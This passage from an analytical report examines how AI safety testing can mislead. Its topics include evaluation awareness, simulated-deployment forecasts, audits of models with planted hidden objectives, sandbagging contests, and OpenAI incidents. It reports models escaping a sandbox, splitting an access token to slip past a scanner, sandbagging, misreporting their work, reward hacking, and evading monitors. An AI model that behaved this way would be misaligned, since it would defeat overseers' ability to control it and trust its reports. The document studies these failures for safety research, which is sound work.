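The results also complicate comparisons over time. Suppose a model correctly identifies the test's aim in 60% of its attempts and guesses prompt injection in the rest. With the success rates above, it would score about 46%. A successor that identified the aim in 90% of attempts but was otherwise identical would score about 57%. The new model may be no more careful with warnings in real work, despite the 11-point improvement, because there is usually no test to guess about.

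According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The approximate match can greatly affect the size of the gap. If real warnings tend to be clearer than those in the test, or real tasks give an agent less reason to ignore them, the models would do better in real work even if they never suspected a test. The experiment with stated objectives avoids this problem by comparing tests with tests, but it can't establish how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses.

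The gap between test scores and behaviour in real work varied so much between models that the test could have ranked them wrongly, though OpenAI found that models with better scores still tended to behave better in real work. If one model scores 50% on the test and 10 points higher in real work, and another scores 40% on the test and 37 points higher in real work, the second is better in real work, at 77% against 60%. Six models are too few to show how often such reversals happen. With that number, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89, in either direction, before unrelated rankings would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time.

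Models sometimes say they are being tested when they are doing real work, and this deserves more attention than it has received. Suppose a model says it is being tested in 70% of tests and 10% of similar real situations, and only one in 100 of all these situations is a test. About one in 15 of its statements would be correct, and in the other cases it would be treating someone's real files as part of an exercise. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that what happens then could depend on what the model thinks the exercise is about.

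### Taking the awareness away

Researchers can partly remove a model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity. They find a pattern that distinguishes tests from real use, then subtract it while the model runs. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described by Longterm Wiki, suppressing one such pattern cut the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test from about 80% to between 0% and 40%. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

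Without the intervention, the tests would have suggested that the model never misbehaved in these scenarios. The result fits the concern that models behave better when they recognise a test, but interfering with a model's internal activity might also make it behave worse for unrelated reasons. One check is to subtract random patterns of the same size, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* did with open models. In a 32-billion-parameter model, strengthening the pattern for awareness doubled or tripled the number of statements about tests, and suppressing it nearly eliminated them. The random patterns did neither. General damage is therefore a less likely explanation for the change in statements, but it could still explain the misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

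So awareness of being tested seems to have improved Sonnet 4.5's behaviour here, as it did when Apollo and OpenAI tested for covert actions. But the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in tests than in real work. An earlier post, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests*, compared realistic prompts with obviously fake ones and found that models may also comply more with harmful requests during a test. The post suggests they may be trying to be helpful or have noticed that nothing real is at stake.

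These findings are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on what it infers a test rewards. A scenario that offers an easy chance to deceive someone looks like a test of honesty, and a model that identifies it as one will probably be honest. A warning in the middle of a programming task is more ambiguous. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it across all these kinds of evaluation. For now, developers can't account for a model's awareness of being tested by always adjusting its failure rate upward.

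Anthropic's 2026 risk report extends its warning about undetected awareness to monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If models understand how the company oversees them better than researchers think, Anthropic can be less confident that they are unable to exploit gaps in that oversight. The company intends to keep other arguments for safety alongside its behavioural tests.

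The author cheema wants Anthropic to go further and measure how awareness affects behaviour. Even if internal signs of awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, we can't tell from that figure whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. According to cheema, the system card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of either. The criticism is fair, because readers of a system card need to know the effect on behaviour more than the rate of awareness, and the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Hsu and Arnesen's changes to the stated objective show that this effect can be measured.

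### Making tests more realistic

If a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results, testers can try to remove the clues. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now starts some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. To measure progress, Anthropic's researchers pair an audit transcript with one from real use and calculate how often a judge mistakes the audit for the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, this would happen half the time. The measure doesn't depend on the tested model saying that it suspects a test, but the judge might miss a clue that the model would notice.

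In its account of safety for long-running models, OpenAI describes building tests from failures it had seen in real use. It found that improving a model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour after deployment. OpenAI reports this only as a general finding, so it is hard to know how large the effect was or how much of it came from other safeguards added at the same time.

OpenAI warns that one generation of models may accept a test environment as real and the next may easily identify it as artificial. Developers therefore can't validate a test's realism once and then keep using it. This is a problem for fixed benchmarks, which are meant to compare successive models. If developers update the scenarios, they must rerun the old models to keep the scores comparable. If they keep the old scenarios, a change in the score may reflect a change in the models' awareness of being tested.

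### Simulating a release

Real users' conversations are more realistic than those testers write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use them to forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, after removing information that could identify users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. An automated grader labels the answers. If 12 answers in 100,000 deceive the user about the use of a tool, for example, the forecast for that kind of deception is 12 per 100,000. After the release, they run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

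Simulating deployment greatly reduced signs that a model was aware of being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that these signs were 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional alignment evaluations than in real traffic. In the simulations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real traffic.

Williams and colleagues mainly tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and also checked it on earlier GPT-5 models. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They fixed the main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at what had happened after release, although they updated the method once in the meantime.

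The forecasts were best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. Forecasts from a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, which OpenAI uses in its system cards, were correct in seven, about as many as guessing would get. Because there were only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the simulation's accuracy is wide, from about 64% to nearly 100%.

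Williams and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and kind of misbehaviour. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and even someone who predicted no change in the rates could get a high correlation.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that simple prediction for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in eight of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these large changes before a release, but they don't know in advance which rates will change. It would be reasonable to use the simulation as a warning of large changes and to be much more careful with the exact rates it predicts.

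The largest error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking that appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, so the cause was mainly the simulated environment rather than a change in what users asked. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

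That is encouraging for chatbots, because engineers can improve the test environment. Agents are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on what a tool returns. If an agent in the simulation opens a different file from the one the old model opened, the simulation has to make up the file's contents. Williams and colleagues got promising results by having a simulator produce the tool responses, but Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in such responses can reveal the simulation even when the conversation is real. The main forecasts left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, the tool in which Hsu and Arnesen found their gap.

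Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on it were weaker but still informative. An independent group could therefore run the same check on models from several companies.

Random samples of ordinary conversations will also contain few of the worst cases. If a model gives dangerous help once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million has an 88% chance of containing no examples. Williams and colleagues therefore still recommend traditional evaluations for stress-testing and for rare, severe harms, even though models recognise many of these evaluations as tests.

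## Would the tests detect a model that hides a flaw?

A clean assessment, like a red team's unsuccessful search, is reassuring only if the assessors would probably have found any serious hidden flaw. That probability is hard to measure, and it matters more than the number of tests they ran.

Take a model that has a 5% chance of such a flaw before anyone assesses it, and assessors who raise a false alarm about 10% of sound models. If they find a real flaw with probability $d$, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is flawed despite a clean assessment:

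$$\frac{0.05\,(1-d)}{0.05\,(1-d)+0.95\times 0.9}.$$

| Probability of detection | Chance of a flaw after a clean assessment | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 33% |

If the tests detect 20% of flawed models, a clean assessment barely changes the original 5% probability that a model is flawed. If they detect 95%, a clean assessment is very informative, but two in three alarms would still be false because so few models are flawed.

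Uncertainty about $d$ also makes a clean result weaker evidence that the model has no flaw. If $d$ is equally likely to be 20% or 95%, the chance of a flaw after a clean assessment is 2.4%, about eight times what it would be if $d$ were known to be 95%.

### Planting flaws for auditors to find

Researchers use models with planted flaws as positive controls, and count how often auditors who don't know what the flaw is find it. They plant the flaws because they can't count how often auditors miss flaws that nobody knows about.

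In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective, and then trained it further to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is little evidence of whether they would find other flaws. The same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

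*AuditBench* avoids these problems by using an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another makes up citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or documents describing it, and then used a milder or stronger form of training to stop the models from confessing.

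The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates one model at a time and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. By default, the agent can only chat with the model and set its standing instructions. With each set of tools, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table gives some of the results.

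| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

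With the three best tools, the model is no longer simply answering a user, so its training not to confess may have less effect. These tools helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it.

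Detection rates varied widely between behaviours. Using only ordinary chat, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. On one group of models, it found hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. This variation affects how much a developer gains by repeating an audit. If every flaw had a 35.5% chance of detection each time, five independent audits would find 89% of flaws. If auditors always found the same 35.5% of flaws and never the rest, five audits would find no more flaws than one audit. The *AuditBench* results lie between these two cases, so a developer would probably gain more from a different kind of audit than from repeating the same one. With Petri's summaries, for example, the agent found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60.

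*AuditBench* measures detection but not false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An agent that always makes ten guesses would be wrong ten times about a sound model, and the experiment does not show how seriously a developer should take its guesses.

### What looking inside the model adds

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, appeals to auditors because it doesn't depend on the model answering honestly. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into many separate patterns, called features, which researchers can label with the topics that activate them. Another, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe a different model's internal activity in words.

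These tools helped with some of the *AuditBench* models. In the group where the agent found the hostility to regulation in only 1 of 16 audits using ordinary chat, it found it in 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 audits with two of the tools that used only prompts, so looking inside the model wasn't necessary.

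Five interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% across a group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that a noisy tool can distract the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

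Auditors can also misinterpret good evidence. One model passed impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

Given these results, a system card's statement that auditors examined a model's internal activity is weak evidence unless readers know how often those auditors find a planted flaw with the same tools. Interpretability may still be useful for audits, because the agent was a fairly small model and a human expert might have learned more from the same clues.

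### When a low score may be deliberate

The flaw a model hides may be a dangerous capability. If a model scores badly on a test of such a capability, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have used a confusing prompt or given it too few tools. The model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. A developer who wrongly concludes that the model lacks the capability could release it with too few safeguards.

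The UK's AI Security Institute ran a contest to test whether testers could recognise sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Two performed worse on at least one test unless the input contained a password, which let the organisers prove that these models could do better. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had harmless habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

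A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. They had the models' parameters and all the test transcripts, could change any input, and could compare each model with a weaker one they knew was not sandbagging. They did not know how the red team had trained the models. In the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours, they could not train the models.

They classified one model out of five correctly. They gave each of the three sound models a probability above 90% of sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Reversing every verdict would have given four right answers. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its stated probabilities.)

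The blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Linear probes of the models' internal activity correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits like the double negatives, so the team didn't rely on them.

### Fine-tuning as a check

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to sixteen correct answers to the test questions, written by a stronger model. The idea is that one worked example can't teach a model much programming or biology, so a model whose score jumps after training on one probably had the ability already.

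This was the most successful method in the contest. A single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The team used the method to catch Cedar and to clear one of the sound models. But they ran out of time to try it on the task where the other sandbagger was underperforming, and they became less suspicious of that model, so they scored only two out of five. Later analysis suggests that they would probably have caught the second sandbagger with more time.

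The method is worse at showing why a score was low. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved after training, so improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. The reason for a low score matters a great deal for claims about the model's goals, but little for claims about its capability. If a model scores 30% before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, the developer should plan for a model that can score 70%, whether the first score came from sandbagging or a bad prompt.

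Fine-tuning also has to use the right task, because training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. For the most dangerous tasks, testers may not know a correct answer to train on, or may not want to write one down. Even when elicitation works well, it only establishes the minimum a model can do. To claim that the model can't do more, a developer has to argue that a determined user with better methods wouldn't get much further.

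Taylor and colleagues warn that password-controlled models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been trained to. The contest also had only two sandbaggers and one team of testers, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. But it shows that skilled people with full access to a model can be confidently wrong about it.

### Anthropic's tests of its own audits

Anthropic has several times tested its audits on models with planted flaws. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. One of the three it missed was a passive form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on research, which auditors could mistake for a lack of ability.

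*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested an audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which sabotaged work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The researchers ran Petri with the same settings as in a real pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results.

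He identified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of more than 97% of being one and each of the others less than 50%. The automated audit alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them, many of which contained minor misbehaviour of other kinds. The two saboteurs it missed had average scores similar to those of the sound models. A developer who publishes only averages may therefore leave out the most important finding in its data.

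Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which is why the title includes the word "overt", and they present the result as a basic check. An audit that failed it would be nearly worthless, but passing it doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that tried to hide its behaviour. The test also had only three saboteurs, so the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from 29% to 100%.

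Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a harder test, using a model that put bugs into code only under conditions that the audit didn't reproduce. The audit missed this behaviour. According to Anthropic, its monitoring of real use did detect the behaviour, and its monitoring of training would have flagged the data used to plant it. The test still shows that a model can pass an audit despite having a serious flaw.

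The share of flawed models that Anthropic caught in these exercises is high but means very little, because most of the models were easy to catch. Of Anthropic's major exercises, only the one with Claude 3.5 Haiku involved extensive work to make the flaw hard to discover.

### The case for Mythos Preview

In its April assessment, Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview had coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful goals that it pursued consistently across many situations. Anthropic recognised that this could be because the model had no such goals, because it hid them, or because the assessment never created a situation that would reveal them.

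Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview wasn't good enough at keeping secrets to have hidden its goals. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. In another test, an automated investigator tried to extract a password that the model was told to protect, and no recent Claude model could protect it reliably over a long conversation.

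These scores are reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. A model with hidden goals might have a reason to do badly on purpose, and the tests would then underestimate its ability to hide a flaw. The audit and these tests could therefore fail together, just as a chatbot and an output filter can miss the same requests.

Anthropic tried many prompts on SHADE-Arena and also tested a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests, but neither did significantly better. Because it did not fine-tune the model on the secret-keeping tasks, Anthropic says it "cannot rule out sandbagging". Training, the remedy that worked in the AI Security Institute's contest, is hard to use here because it could teach the model to get past a monitor, which is the skill the test is supposed to measure.

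Another reason Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely is that scores on the secret side tasks changed plausibly from one generation of models to the next. It doubts that Mythos Preview could have matched that trend on purpose without mentioning it in its reasoning. But the less capable Claude Opus 4.6 protected the password better than Mythos Preview did, which Anthropic calls surprising. In one transcript from a separate test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview also deliberately chose a worse-scoring submission to look less suspicious. Anthropic is "moderately confident" that sandbagging didn't undermine its evaluations, but less confident than it was for earlier models.

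In an analysis for Redwood Research on 31 July 2026, Alexa Pan agreed with the assessment's conclusion but doubted its evidence. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it also based this rating on what it saw when its staff used the model for real work, on monitoring, and on people still checking the model's important results. Someone could find these enough for a model of this ability and still think that the secret-keeping tests add little.

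### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

All these detection rates come from flaws that researchers planted, and they can plant only flaws they have thought of. Natural flaws might be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Their auditing agent also knew there was something to find, and an auditor who has examined ten sound models in a row may stop looking sooner.

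There are also good reasons to expect natural flaws to be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers who want a demanding test can train a model to resist auditors, while ordinary training may not push a model so directly towards concealment. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, so their written reasoning did not reveal the strategy, whereas a model that reasoned its way to the same strategy might reveal it there. Anthropic also argues that a model with the same bad goals in most situations would have many chances to make a mistake. This argument is weaker for flaws that appear only in rare situations, for which the company relies more on monitoring.

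Anthropic also tried to produce more natural flaws by making four misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with realistic variants of its own training process. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparable models without the flaw. A short manual review found highly concerning deception in all four. It also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in the four comparison models, so the auditors could not treat every bad sign as evidence of a planted flaw.

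This is probably the closest anyone has come to a natural flaw, but the researchers still chose the conditions that produced it. Nobody knows whether the next serious flaw will look more like these or like the one that Anthropic's audit missed. The answer matters because detection rates can vary widely. In *AuditBench*, the best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models to audit, while the average tool found 22.2% in the hardest group, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If the prior chance of a flaw is 5% and the false alarm rate is 10%, a clean audit would leave a 0.8% chance of a flaw at the first detection rate and a 4.4% chance at the second.

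## What has real use revealed that testing missed?

People discover some natural flaws while using a model. If the developer publishes what its tests had found beforehand, outsiders can work out where the testing went wrong. OpenAI has published two detailed accounts of this kind. For comparison, it also held back a model in September 2026 because of its test results.

### An update that users liked

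OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update with fixed evaluations of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and looking at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

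The fixed evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some staff said the model "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company relied on the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday the 27th, the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached a great many people within a few days.

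The A/B test's main weakness was that it relied on users' approval. People often like flattery, so their approval is poor evidence that a model isn't flattering them. The test also wasn't independent of the training, because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added as a new reward signal. OpenAI thinks that signal probably favoured agreeable answers. A larger test would not have helped. If 52% of users prefer the new version because it flatters them, 1,000 comparisons measure that preference to within about 3 percentage points and 100,000 to within 0.3, but neither shows why users prefer it.

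OpenAI now says that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. But as with a red-team campaign, how much weight their doubts deserved depends on how often they doubt bad updates and how often they doubt good ones. OpenAI published neither rate, and one case isn't enough to estimate them.

The company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them exactly. It had previously used tests of deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

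### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company doesn't say how the model had scored on those evaluations.

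In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability, got out and submitted its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo its effects, because other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

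In another case, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A scanner blocked the attempt when it detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them later, when the scanner would not detect the whole token.

Here the tests failed because they were too unlike the real work, above all in length. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being one the user would object to, a test of 20 actions has a 2% chance of including such an action, and a task of 2,000 actions has an 86% chance. Even this understates the difference for a model that needs an hour to find its way out, since a half-hour test would never show the escape. (The contest entry was itself part of an internal evaluation, so a long test of ability exposed a safety problem that the safety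 tests had missed.)

OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the full sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards detected considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The replay is weak evidence about new situations, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

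The blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with pausing access and reporting the episode candidly, but objects that the fixes mostly block the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. If so, a more capable model will find gaps that nobody has patched. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions does address the model's behaviour, and the company says this training kept the model aligned for longer. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the model wrote, while disguising the token, that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

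### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

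Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which nobody has named publicly. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was, however, less likely to stop before finishing a task. A developer who measured only task completion would have seen an improvement, much as OpenAI saw one when it measured only what users liked about GPT-4o.

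This time OpenAI had tests for the relevant behaviour, compared the results with those of an earlier model, and acted on them. That fits the promise it made in 2025, though we can't tell whether it did so because of the promise.

We also can't confirm that the tests were right, because the model never reached the public. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved acceptably in use, cancelling it was a mistake, and the public has almost no way to learn about mistakes of this kind, though it does hear about mistaken releases.

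Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. Its system card, quoted by thezvi, rates it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So the model OpenAI released in place of GPT-6.1 Astra still had some problem with honest reporting, which was one of the reasons for holding GPT-6.1 Astra back.

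### Tests built from failures

Several times in 2026, AI agents under test acted on computer systems outside the test. These incidents are more relevant to whether developers test safely than to assurances about released products. In the incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses, testers deliberately ran models without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and in some, a setup mistake had left internet access open. The incidents are still some evidence about the models, because Anthropic attributes them partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

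Developers can also use failures like these to build new tests. After one such incident, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that at maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial effort to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had not built training tasks to imitate this test, but it did penalise cheating on other tasks during training.

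Sol is close to a positive control here, so Astra's clean result is stronger evidence than it would be alone. Astra may still have recognised the test.

The test is also narrow. The card warns that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real settings, and another result in the same card gives a reason for caution. When the models ran into a warning or a restriction during simulated office work, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for Sol. (Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that models may do better than this in real work.)

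The next failure may be of a kind that no earlier incident suggested. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI received complaints in late August that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research, and then built tests to investigate. Astra met 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety scenarios and 16% in scenarios about basic capabilities. The engineers found no evidence of deliberate sabotage, and suspect that training accidentally rewarded the model for silently avoiding sensitive work instead of openly refusing it.

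A developer can also make a test less informative by training on it, as the work of Chen and colleagues on single benchmarks suggests. It helps to reserve some of the incidents for testing only.

### Releasing in stages

OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that testing before release must be combined with limited, monitored use. A staged release gives the model to a few users first, and to more if nothing goes wrong. Each stage tests the model on real tasks and limits how many people a failure can affect. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, a stage of 10,000 uses has about a 10% chance of including a failure, while a stage of a million uses would include about ten failures.

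OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted internal use before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

A stage of a release provides evidence only if someone can recognise a failure when it happens. OpenAI's A/B test of a bad GPT-4o update was a small first stage, and it made the company more confident in the update. Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, employees who use a coding agent are rarely looking for help with a weapon. And a few weeks of use can't reveal harm that takes months to build up, as emotional dependence on a chatbot might.

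### From incidents to rates

A single failure in use proves that a model can fail in that way, and often points to a test that nobody had thought to run. It doesn't show how common the failure is. OpenAI doesn't say how many flattering answers GPT-4o gave, or how many tasks its long-running model attempted and how many failures occurred. Most published reports of AI incidents don't show how common the failures are either, and neither do crash reports for self-driving cars.

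Published incidents are also a selective sample of failures, because someone has to notice a failure and the company usually has to decide to disclose it. If one company has 10 serious failures and publishes eight, and another has 40 and publishes four, the first will look twice as bad despite having a quarter as many failures. The three main cases here all come from OpenAI, which may reflect its willingness to publish as much as its models' behavior. Some failures are also easier to notice than others. thezvi points out that models have mostly escaped their sandboxes to deliver finished work, which makes the escape obvious. An escape for some other purpose might go unnoticed.

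Monitoring all use reduces this selection and provides a total from which to calculate rates. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red teaming, and no real conversation set off a top-severity alert. Even if there were only 10 million runs, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of top-severity alerts.

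However, that bound applies only to alerts. If the monitor detects only one in 100 of the worst cases, the bound on the cases themselves is 3 in 100,000. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. If there were ten such reports, we could say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 74% of the failures that employees notice and report. That figure would not apply to failures that a model conceals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

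The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives another rate, from a simulated deployment of Astra and Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the tasks are independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

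So there is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks, but Astra's rate of serious flags is less certain. Its 95% interval is about 0.04% to 0.09%, which doesn't account for mistakes by the monitor that assigned the flags. The simulation produced 6 to 13 serious flags per 10,000 tasks, while monitoring of real use produced at most one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. The models, the tasks and the meaning of the severity levels may all have differed, so neither figure can substitute for the other.

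OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a search for new kinds of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations used in the study. The search found only one, calculator hacking, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. The company says an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. For fairly common failures, this evidence is more informative and more reassuring than a handful of famous incidents. But OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 5,000 failures in a billion messages.

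## How do developers argue from test results to a claim of safety?

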